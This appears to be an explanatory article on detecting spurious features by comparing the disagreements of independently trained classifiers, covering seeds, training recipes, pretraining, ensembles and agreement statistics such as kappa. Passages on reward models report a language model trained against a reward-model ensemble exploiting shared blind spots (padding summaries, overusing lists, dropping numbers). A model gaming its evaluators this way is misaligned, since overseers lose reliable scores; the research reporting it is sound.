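# Using Disagreement Between Independently Trained Classifiers to Detect Spurious Features

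## Spurious features and why equally accurate classifiers differ

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labeling a photograph "cow" or "camel". Engineers usually make one by training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a large set of examples. Training checks only the answers, not which features (properties of the input) the model used to reach them, so a model can get the right label from a feature that has little to do with what the label is meant to describe. Machine learning researchers call such a feature spurious, or a shortcut. Two classifiers with the same test score can use different features, so they may label some inputs differently. Comparing separately trained models on those inputs is one way to find shortcuts that ordinary test scores miss.

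### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual example of a spurious feature, a thought experiment about photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. A neural network trained on these photographs learns to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", so it fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach.

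Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a commercial image recogniser on real photographs of cows. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For two pictures of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "beach" and "water" but not "cow". Their main experiment used automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier misidentified the animal in 19% of pictures from camera sites it had trained on and 41% of those from new sites. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%, roughly halving the gap in percentage points. The surroundings therefore probably explain part of the gap, but even with most of the background removed, the error was more than twice as high at new sites.

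*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses a more extreme version of the example, in which every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand. Sorting by animal and sorting by background then both fit the data perfectly.

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| **Cow** | In the training data. Both rules answer "cow". | Not in the training data. Animal rule: "cow". Background rule: "camel". |
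| **Camel** | Not in the training data. Animal rule: "camel". Background rule: "cow". | In the training data. Both rules answer "camel". |

The training photographs fill two of the four cells, and in those cells the rules always give the same label. A single labelled picture of a cow on sand would distinguish the rules, while a million more photographs from the same source would not. Such a picture is a shortcut-breaking example, an input on which the spurious feature and the intended one predict different labels.

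The standard test of a classifier cannot distinguish the two rules either. Engineers hold back some labelled examples from the same source as the training data and measure accuracy on them. Here the held-out photographs fall into the same two cells, so both rules score 100%. The rules give different answers only on shifted data, in which features occur together in different proportions than in training. If a quarter of the photographs from a coastal farm show cows on sand, the background rule gets that quarter wrong.

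### What makes a feature spurious

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, because it arose by chance or because a third factor drives both variables. Machine learning researchers rarely use this definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found only 12 that did. More often, papers called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise to new data (126 papers), because the feature is irrelevant to the task (104), because relying on it does harm (80), or because a human would not use it (53). Some papers gave several reasons. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what the developer wants and is rarely a property of the data alone.

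The cow photographs show why the definition of a spurious feature has to mention a purpose. If a mapping project wants the same pictures sorted by terrain, the background becomes the intended feature and the animal becomes the shortcut. The intended feature is the one that the people who chose the label wanted it to track. A spurious feature is a different one that also predicts the label in the training data, and it can therefore fail elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues instead call a correlation spurious if one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. The two criteria usually, but not always, identify the same features. Bell and Wang point out that the height of the tides predicts how bright the nights are, because the moon drives both. A statistician would call this relation spurious, but it could still be useful for prediction.

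How closely the shortcut follows the label also matters. The correlation is complete if the shortcut matches the label in every training example, as in the table above, and incomplete if there are exceptions. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine an incomplete correlation in which 80% of the cows in one set of photographs are on pasture, and 90% in another set from a different country. If 10% of all the animals stand on the "wrong" ground, the background rule errs on 10% of held-out photographs and the animal rule on none, so an ordinary test can distinguish them. If only one animal in a thousand does, the background rule is just a tenth of a percentage point less accurate, which is easy to overlook.

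### Underspecification

Which of the two rules a network learns can depend on random choices in training. A training recipe is everything that determines how a model is made except the random seed: the data, the architecture (the network's layout), any pretraining, the objective and the settings. The seed is a number that sets the random choices, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the examples, so running one recipe with different seeds produces different models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a recipe underspecified when it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. They compare it to a system of equations that has many solutions because it has more unknowns than equations.

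Lee and colleagues write the set of such models as

F^ε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε }

Here F is the set of functions the model could represent, L(f) is the expected loss of f on data from the training source (here, its error rate), and ε is a small tolerance. They call this the ε-optimal set. Under complete correlation, it contains both the animal rule and the background rule even when ε is zero. With 10% exceptions, it no longer contains the background rule once ε falls below 0.10. Other authors call nearly the same set the Rashomon set, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the importance of individual features varied substantially between its members.

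Held-out accuracy cannot be used to choose among the members of the set, because they give the same labels to nearly all familiar inputs. Two models can label an input differently only if at least one of them is wrong about it. The share of inputs on which they differ is therefore at most the sum of their error rates, which is at most 2ε for two members of the set. For example, two models that each err on 1% of familiar data agree on at least 98% of it. This bound does not limit how often they differ on inputs in the empty cells of the table, because the training source never produces such inputs.

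Models that score almost equally on an objective other than accuracy can also differ. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied models that adjust themselves to new, unlabelled images by making their own predictions more confident. Five runs on blurred photographs, differing only in their random seed, reached similar objective values, between 0.241 and 0.249 (lower is better), but their accuracies ranged from 33% to 45%. The run with the best objective value had the second-lowest accuracy.

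Some shortcuts are what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failures, which don't come from underspecification. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate possible model on held-out data had to use the ink. Every run of the recipe would probably learn the same shortcut in such a case, so comparing the runs would reveal little. In the cow example, by contrast, the animal alone is enough for perfect accuracy, and the data don't determine which rule a run will learn.

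### What follows from a disagreement

If two models give different labels to an input that has only one correct label, at least one of them is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the correct label. The inequality above uses this fact to give a lower bound on their combined error rates. If two models disagree on 30% of a set of unlabelled photographs, their error rates add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more. The bound requires each photograph to have only one correct label, because two models could label a photograph of a cow and a camel differently and both be right.

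When two models agree, both may be right, or both may use the same shortcut. For example, two classifiers that rely on the background will both label a cow on a beach as a camel. Models trained the same way are prone to this because training tends to settle on the simplest feature that works, whatever the random seed. Some researchers therefore deliberately train models to disagree. Detecting a shortcut that every model shares requires other tests.

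A disagreement also doesn't show which model is right. Someone has to label the input to find out, and even the correct model may have relied on another spurious feature. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes two image classifiers that had strong accuracy on a task involving glasses but relied on different features, including quite distinct spurious ones.

Models can also give different answers while using the same features. Lee and colleagues give the extreme case of a two-class model and a second one that always outputs the opposite label on the new data. The two models disagree on every new example but use exactly the same information. In a more realistic case, two classifiers that both rely on the animal's shape may disagree about a blurred calf because they draw the line between the classes in slightly different places. Conversely, equally accurate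 models may rely on different evidence even where their predictions match, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes. For example, the two rules for cows and camels use different evidence but agree on every training photograph.

### Models that differ only in their seed

D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, wanted to know how far underspecification affects systems that people use. They trained models several times with the same recipe, changing only something that ought not to matter, usually the seed, and confirmed that the models scored almost the same on held-out data. Then they ran stress tests, which probe behaviour that held-out accuracy doesn't measure. Some tests compared accuracy across subgroups, some used shifted data, and some changed one aspect of an input to see whether the output changed. They expected the average score to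 drop on these tests, and took a spread between the models' results as the sign of underspecification.

The vision study trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On ordinary ImageNet test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's rank on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its rank on the corrupted images. The effect varied with the type of corruption, and changes in brightness produced a standard deviation of only 0.3 points.

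Copies with nearly equal accuracy can also disagree on many images. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in varied settings and positions, the copies all scored close to 26%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Yet two copies gave different labels to 51% of the images on average, compared with 25% on ImageNet photographs from the same classes. Part of that increase is expected, because models that are wrong on about three-quarters of the images have more room to differ. An average pair agreed on 49% of the ObjectNet images, but each model was right on only about 26%, so the two gave the same wrong label on at least about 23%.

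The language experiments identify a recognisable spurious feature, the link between gender and occupation, that some models used much more than others. The pixelation test showed only that the models differ. The group pretrained BERT, a language model, with five seeds, and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All the resulting models matched human ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). The stress test compared how similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between this gap in ratings and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some models and 0.3 in others, and it had little relation to how well a model did on the main task.

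A medical case is less clear-cut. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease, again differing only in seed, varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. The new set had only 287 images, but the group judged sample size an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007). Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons between medical imaging methods with a seed-to-seed standard deviation of one percentage point. They found that a claimed gain of about one point was likely to be false, however large the test set.

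Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, refined the result on images by separating real differences in accuracy between networks from the noise of a finite test set. Across 1,000 smaller ResNets trained on ImageNet, the real standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ImageNet's own distribution and 0.257 on sketches of the same classes. The accuracy of networks trained with different seeds therefore varies even less on familiar data than their test scores do, and it varies more under distribution shift.

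On the other side, *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data often rise together across many models. It reports no clear contradiction with D'Amour and colleagues, and the findings are compatible because a better model may usually transfer better while two equally good ones still differ. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, is harder to reconcile with their findings. Leaving out two datasets that score a small and naturally noisy subgroup, its average standard deviation was only slightly higher on shifted data (2.6 points) than on familiar data (2.0). *WILDS* suggests this is because each of its datasets draws on several training sources and includes shifted examples for choosing between models. Photographs of cows from several countries would have a similar effect, since some would probably fall in the empty cells.

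## Choosing models to compare

Comparing classifiers can expose a shortcut only if some of them rely on it more than others. To get models that differ, an engineer can change the random seed, the part of the data each model trains on, the training objective, the architecture or the pretraining data. Changes later in this list usually make models differ more but also tend to require more resources.

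### Changing only the seed

Training another model with a new seed only requires rerunning the same recipe. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, starting each run from the same pretrained weights. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, and the model had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

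On held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch word-overlap shortcuts, such as answering that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This shortcut fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these swapped pairs, accuracy averaged 19% and ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Because HANS has only two possible answers, implied or not implied, the best and worst models must have disagreed on 66% of the swapped pairs, nearly ten times the average rate on the MNLI pairs.

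Other HANS pairs produced almost no disagreement, because every model failed on them. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers, but no model got more than 4% of such passive sentences right. Any two models therefore agreed on at least 92% of them, nearly always on the wrong answer. Comparing the 100 seeds thus revealed the word-overlap shortcut in swapped sentences but almost completely missed it in passive ones. All 100 models also mislabelled the same 526 of the 9,815 held-out MNLI examples, about a third of each model's errors. Some of these arguably have wrong labels in the dataset. In others, the two sentences share many words but the first does not imply the second, and McCoy and colleagues count these as further evidence of the shortcut.

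How many seeds an engineer needs depends on how often a run avoids the shortcut. Suppose, as a simplification, that a share p of runs avoid it completely and the rest follow it completely. The probability that k runs include at least one of each kind is

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

If one run in ten avoids the shortcut, three runs have a 27% chance of including both a model that uses it and one that doesn't. The chance rises to 65% with ten runs and reaches 95% with 29. If no run avoids the shortcut, adding seeds won't help. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that trained 100 copies of each of six network types on data that fitted two rules equally well. Some types learned the same rule in every run. In other types, some copies mostly followed one rule and some mostly followed the other.

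### Ordinary ensembles when a shortcut breaks

An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs an engineer combines, usually by averaging their probabilities. The members of a standard ensemble differ only in their random seed, and researchers often read disagreement between them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) studied how a shortcut in the training data affects this disagreement. They trained ensembles of three networks to sort handwritten digits into three groups (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9). In some versions of the data, a colour revealed the group in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. The colour covered either the whole image or a single pixel.

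They measured disagreement by

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

Here p_m is the list of probabilities that member m assigns to the classes, p̄ is the average of these lists over the M members, and H is entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. Suppose there are three classes and three members. If each member is certain of a different class, the average is evenly spread and each member's own entropy is zero, so I is at its maximum. If every member gives all three classes the same probability, I is zero.

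The test images showed zeros, which belong to none of the groups. Members trained without a shortcut disagreed fully on only a few images. When colour covered the whole image in 95% or more of the training data, the members confidently chose different groups for most of the zeros. The single coloured pixel had a similar but weaker effect, and when it marked every training image, the members began to agree again later in training. Wimmer and colleagues point out that a shortcut does not always cause disagreement, because all the members can learn to rely on it. Their test also does not show what happens when the shortcut points to a wrong answer, because a zero has no right group.

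Hidayat (2026) tested that case in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* Hidayat placed handwritten digits on photographs and gave each digit its own set of N backgrounds, so that in training the background always revealed the digit. A larger N made this shortcut harder to learn. For the test, Hidayat reassigned the sets of backgrounds to other digits, so the background no longer matched the correct digit.

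With eight backgrounds per digit, a single small network got 71.3% of these images right, and an average of eight networks got 88.4%. Averaging cannot change a label that all the networks agree on, so on at least 17% of the images, some other network must have disagreed with the first. Averaging also reduced the share of images that received the label of their background from 26.9% to 16.3%.

The gain almost disappeared at either extreme. With very few backgrounds per digit, nearly every prediction followed the background, and adding networks did not help. With 32 or more, a single network scored above 91%. Hidayat did not measure disagreement directly, and networks can disagree without making their average more accurate. But the results suggest that ordinary ensembles are most informative when the shortcut is hard enough for some runs to miss it on some images. When the shortcut is easy,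 the networks rarely disagree, which is one reason other researchers train models to disagree.

### Changing the subset, objective or architecture

Training each model on a different random subset of the data takes about as much compute as changing the seed, but each model trains on fewer examples and usually becomes less accurate. It also does little when the spurious feature is perfectly correlated with the label. If every cow in the full dataset stands on grass, so does every cow in a random half of it. *Different way classifiers can be diverse*, a blog post about telling lions from huskies, predicts that new seeds and new subsets would both lead to roughly the same classifier, "white vs yellow-brown". Subsets from different sources, such as photographs of cows from two countries, are more promising when the spurious correlation is stronger in some sources than in others.

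Adding a network trained with a different objective can help more than adding many networks trained with new seeds. When Hidayat switched from squared error to cross-entropy, the more common choice for classifiers, a single network's accuracy on the reassigned backgrounds fell from 71% to about 38% (again with eight backgrounds per digit). Averaging eight cross-entropy networks left accuracy at about 37%. An engineer with only cross-entropy networks would have gained nothing from eight seeds, while adding one squared-error network would have produced disagreement on at least a third of the images. This requires an additional training run and perhaps some tuning.

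The architecture mattered even more in this experiment. On the same images, two larger networks scored 13.0% and 26.6%, although Hidayat kept only runs that scored at least 90% on familiar data. Hidayat suggests that the larger networks had enough capacity to memorise which backgrounds went with which digit. The result comes from one training recipe and an artificial dataset, and Hidayat does not present it as a general rule about large networks, but it shows that a small network can be useful in a panel.

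Other shortcuts appear in almost every architecture. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) examined which feature networks learn when several could solve the task. Preferences were largely the same across simple feedforward networks, ResNets and Vision Transformers, and across different initial weights. The paper argues that networks favour features with a short description. This is compatible with Hidayat's result, since memorising 80 separate photographs takes much more capacity than detecting a colour. Changing the architecture is therefore more likely to expose a complicated shortcut than a simple one.

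In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) made the widest comparison of training recipes, covering 82 image classifiers. They paired a standard ResNet-50 with models that differed from it in seed, hyperparameters (such as learning rate), architecture, objective or training dataset. To keep differences in overall accuracy from driving the result, they mostly used models that scored between 74% and 78% on ImageNet. The number of images that exactly one model in a pair labelled correctly rose from one type of difference to the next, in the order listed above.

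ALIGN, a model trained to match images with text, was at the far end of the range. It can label ImageNet photographs "zero-shot", meaning without training on ImageNet's labels. ResNet-50 scored 76.5% alone and ALIGN 75.5%, but the two combined reached 83.4%. Their errors must therefore have overlapped much less than their similar scores might suggest.

The models' internal features also overlapped less as the recipes diverged. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues pooled the features of ResNet-50 with those of a second model, ranked them by a measure of diversity, and counted how many they needed for 76% accuracy. They needed 2,304 features when the second model differed only in its seed, 2,057 when it differed in settings, 1,392 in architecture, and 512 in dataset. These counts measure how much the models' features duplicate one another, but identifying the features requires probes or specially fine-tuned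 classifiers.

The study gives good evidence for changing the whole training recipe, but weaker evidence about whether the objective or the dataset matters more. Only two of the 82 models changed the objective while keeping the dataset, and the pairs whose errors differed most tended to change both. A difference in errors also need not involve a shortcut. CLIP, another model trained on images and text, did better than ResNet-50 on classes related to people and their products, while ResNet-50 did better on nature. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that this reflects how CLIP's training data was collected. Many disagreements between such models probably arise because one has learned a subject better than the other.

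### Changing the pretraining

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so engineers often make several classifiers from one pretrained model. This limits how much the classifiers can differ. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) lists three sources of randomness in fine-tuning BERT: the initial weights of the new output layer, the order of the data, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The weights tend to stay close to their pretrained values, and averaging the resulting models brings only a small gain.

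*To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev et al., 2023) describes the same limit in terms of the loss landscape, which assigns a loss to every possible setting of the weights. Models fine-tuned from one starting point end up in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. Searching that basin more widely improved ensembles of these models, but models that left it lost the benefits of pretraining. An engineer can therefore get only limited variety from one pretrained model without making the classifiers worse. Even so, McCoy's 100 models shared their pretraining and differed greatly on swapped sentences, so models with the same pretraining can still vary in how much they use a particular shortcut.

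McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating the pretraining as well would make the models vary even more. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned their five pretrained versions of BERT on MNLI. Held-out accuracy varied by less than one percentage point, but accuracy on HANS and other stress tests varied much more, both among fine-tunings of one pretrained model and between some of the pretrained models. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that pretraining can affect a model's robustness regardless of fine-tuning. BERT is small by current standards, and newer models may vary less. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work in which repeated pretraining of the Pythia language models was broadly stable, with a few outlier runs.

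In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured differences between reward models that go undetected when all the models share a pretraining run. A reward model scores an answer by predicting how much people would prefer it, and developers use these scores to choose between a language model's answers or to train it further. The group pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, with up to three billion parameters. They changed only the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text drawn from a common collection. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. Within each set of 25, accuracy on held-out data was nearly the same, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

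Reward models that share a pretraining run overrate the same outputs. In one test, a reward model chose the summary it scored highest out of 64 candidates, and other reward models then scored that summary. At the largest model size, the chosen summaries averaged 2.88 from the model that chose them, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining run, and 2.35 from models with different pretraining runs. Summaries chosen without regard to score averaged 0.67. The score fell by 0.25 when only the fine-tuning seed changed and by 0.53 when the pretraining seed changed too, so a comparison within one pretraining run would have revealed less than half of the overrating.

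Choices between answers followed the same pattern. When choosing among 16 summaries, two of the largest models picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they did not. Random picks would match about 6% of the time.

Separate pretraining runs did not remove every shared failure. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models to earn high scores from an average of five reward models, each with its own pretraining run. An assistant trained this way wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, although those people preferred were only slightly longer than those they rejected. When the task rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All five reward models gave higher scores for these changes, so comparing their scores did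 not reveal the problem. The five had different seeds but learned from the same preference data and the same general collection of text.

Pretraining data can change which feature a classifier relies on. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes a small ResNet trained to tell dogs from cats in photographs where the animal's colour was a shortcut. Without pretraining, the network relied on colour, but when pretrained on ImageNet, which includes dogs and cats, it relied more on species. The two versions should therefore disagree about animals whose colour is unusual for their species in the training data, and the comparison requires training only one small network from scratch. It would probably work less well if the pretraining data had little to do with the intended feature.

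Pretraining a new model is expensive, but an engineer can often use existing ones. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) starts from a pool of pretrained models that differ in size or in the part of a large dataset they were trained on. For each new task, the method usually takes 15 of these models, fine-tunes each with four learning-rate schedules, and builds an ensemble from the resulting 60 models.

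### Errors that the models share

Adding models helps less when their errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work this out for reward models and similar evaluators. Suppose there are J evaluators, the error of each has variance σ², and the average correlation between two evaluators' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

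This equals the variance from a smaller number of evaluators with uncorrelated errors, namely

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Four evaluators count as four if their errors are uncorrelated, but as only 1.6 if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more evaluators can't bring the total above two. In a test on real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four counted as about 1.5. However, they measured errors against the scores of another learned model, and random noise in those scores looks like an error that all the evaluators share, so the true figure could be somewhat higher.

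Disagreement reveals only the part of the error that averaging removes. If the evaluators have no constant differences in how they score a prompt, the expected disagreement (the variance of their scores around the mean) is

σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

As ρ approaches one, disagreement falls to zero, but the error of the average does not shrink. Afrin and Shihab also prove that it is impossible to identify the shared part of the error from the scores alone. Each score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an error. If all the evaluators overrate long answers by the same amount, their scores are identical to those accurate evaluators would give if long answers really were that much better. Only outside evidence, such as answers that someone has checked, can distinguish the two cases.

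Averaging still has some value. Afrin and Shihab had evaluators choose among 32 attempted solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging five evaluators raised the share of correct choices by about three percentage points over single evaluators and reduced overrating. None of the more elaborate ways of weighting the evaluators clearly beat the plain average. The attempts came from a weak model that solved only 3% of the problems, so the test had little power to distinguish between the methods.

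Models that share a frozen feature extractor are even less independent. To save computing, engineers often keep a large pretrained network fixed and train only small predictors on its output. Every predictor then has the form g(φ(x)), where φ is the frozen network and g is the small part. If two inputs produce the same φ(x), each predictor gives them the same output, so the predictors disagree equally on both. Training g with different seeds cannot recover information that φ has discarded.

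Predictors can also fail together because they fail to use information that the frozen network does provide. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three predictors on features from DINOv2, a frozen image network, to forecast how a simulated robot would push a block. On a slippery floor, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual size, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level, and an alarm based on disagreement went off less often than on the normal floor. A change in lighting that didn't affect the physics raised disagreement by 13%.

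The frozen features did carry some evidence of the slippery floor. A small classifier could use them to distinguish it from the normal floor with a score of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the predictors did not use this evidence. Their errors barely changed when Khan and Šiljak removed the block's motion from their input images. The training data contained only one level of friction, so training did little to make the predictors use motion, much as training on photographs of cows on grass does little to make a classifier recognize the animal itself. The features carried little evidence of a smaller change in friction or of a sluggish robot arm, with scores of about 0.6 compared with 0.88 from the raw images.

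Khan and Šiljak argue that a more diverse ensemble would not solve the problem, because nothing in training would lead its members to use the motion. They did not test predictors with different feature extractors, but name this as a next step. Their case concerns forecasting, but the argument applies to classifiers whenever nothing in the training data would lead any of them to use the intended feature.

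### Panels for a small and a large budget

A good panel of models to compare includes different training recipes, because models retrained with new seeds often learn the same shortcut. It also includes several seeds of each recipe, because one run may be unusual. McCoy's best and worst models on swapped sentences came from the same recipe, so a gap that large between single models from two recipes could be due to the seeds alone. An engineer can measure how much models from the same recipe disagree to see how much retraining noise to expect, then compare that with the disagreement between models from different recipes.

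The following panels are reasonable starting points, though no study has established the best numbers.

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Recipes** | Two public pretrained models with different pretraining data and objectives | Four pretrained models from different data, each fine-tuned with two objectives |
| **Seeds per recipe** | 3 | 5 |
| **Total models** | 6 | 40 |
| **Pairs within a recipe** | 6 | 80 |
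| **Pairs across recipes** | 9 | 700 |

The models in the small panel differ in both pretraining data and objective because Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found the least related errors between models that differ in both. However, a disagreement won't show which of the two differences caused it. Fine-tuning the whole of each model is safer than training small predictors on frozen features because the models can then recover information that the pretrained features lack. If only one pretrained model suits the task, a small network trained from scratch can supply the second recipe, as in the dogs-and-cats example.

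The large panel includes every combination of pretrained model and fine-tuning objective, so an engineer can see how much each contributes. D'Amour and colleagues used a smaller panel of this kind to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. They trained three types of recurrent network, which process sequences, with five seeds each. All 15 models performed about equally well on held-out patients. They then altered the recorded time of day and removed some laboratory tests, which partly reflect hospital routine. Performance fell and varied more between models, and both network type and seed affected how much it fell. Two networks that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times.

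Within either panel, the models should have similar held-out accuracy, because a weak model will disagree with a strong one whether or not a shortcut is involved. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' range of four percentage points is a sensible guide. A less accurate model may still be worth including if its recipe is very different. In their study, adding a version of CLIP that scored 63.3% to a ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%.

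Any money left over is usually better spent on another training recipe than on a sixth seed, because models from one recipe tend to make the same errors. But if only a few runs avoid a shortcut, an engineer might need dozens of seeds to find one that does. Fine-tuning a small model dozens of times is affordable, and McCoy and colleagues have published the weights of all 100 models they fine-tuned.

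## Measuring agreement between models

The simplest way to compare two classifiers in a panel is by their disagreement rate, the share of inputs to which they give different labels. If two models label 80 of 1,000 photographs differently, their disagreement rate is 8%. Computing this rate doesn't require correct labels, so an engineer can use any collection of unlabelled photographs.

The disagreement rate depends heavily on accuracy. It cannot exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, so two models that each misclassify 2% of the photographs disagree on at most 4%, whatever features they use. Two models that each misclassify 40% may disagree often because they make so many mistakes, even if both rely on the animal's shape. A raw disagreement rate therefore has to be compared with the rate that the models' accuracies alone would produce.

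### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, made this comparison with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure how far two people agree when they sort the same items. They call the result error consistency. It uses only whether each answer was right or wrong, so it requires correct labels. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two models with the same accuracies would reach if their errors were independent. With accuracies p₁ and p₂, both would be right on a share p₁p₂ of the inputs and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so

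c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two models with 90% accuracy would match on 82% of inputs by chance, and two with 50% accuracy on only half. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The measure is one if the models err on exactly the same inputs, zero if their errors overlap as much as they would by chance, and negative if they overlap less than that.

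Suppose that two pairs of models label the same 1,000 images, and that all four models are 90% accurate.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | 860 | 812 |
| **Both wrong** | 60 | 12 |
| **One right, one wrong** | 80 | 176 |
| **Observed agreement** | 0.920 | 0.824 |
| **Expected agreement** | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| **Kappa** | 0.56 | 0.02 |

Each model makes 100 errors. The two models in pair A share 60 errors and those in pair B share 12, while chance would give 10 in either pair. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for equally accurate models, kappa is the share of results, both right and wrong, that one model would have to copy from the other if it got the rest right or wrong at random. Kappa for pair A is 0.56, so its models are as alike as if one had copied 56% of its results from the other.

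Kappa cannot fall far below zero when both models are accurate. If two models with 90% accuracy never erred on the same image in a set of 1,000, both would be right on 800 images and only one would be right on the other 200, so kappa would be −0.11. A kappa near zero therefore means that two such models differ almost as much as they can.

Geirhos and colleagues compared convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. On 160 line drawings, the highest kappa between any two networks was 0.79, even though one had 18 layers and the other had 121 and came from a different family of architectures. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, a ResNet-50 and a network modelled on the primate visual system had a kappa of 0.71. Human observers averaged 0.33 with one another and 0.07 with the ResNet-50. Earlier work with these images had found that ImageNet networks favour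 texture over shape, so a shared reliance on texture probably explains much of this pattern. The pattern also fits the evidence that changing only the architecture often leaves a simple shortcut in place.

A high kappa does not prove that two models use the same features. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two sorting algorithms that work differently but always return the same list. They regard similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy.

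### The ceiling set by unequal accuracy

Kappa corrects for the agreement that accuracy produces by chance, but it is still hard to interpret when the two accuracies differ. Suppose one model is 95% accurate and the other 70%. Both can be right on at most 70% of the inputs and both wrong on at most 5%, so observed agreement cannot exceed 0.75. Expected agreement is 0.665 + 0.015 = 0.68. The highest possible kappa is therefore

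(0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.22

even if the better model errs only where the weaker one does. In general, the ceiling is

κ_max = (1 − |p₁ − p₂| − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues mostly used models with accuracies between 74% and 78%. For a pair with accuracies at the two ends of this range, the ceiling is 0.89, which is easily high enough to distinguish pairs of similar models from pairs of dissimilar ones.

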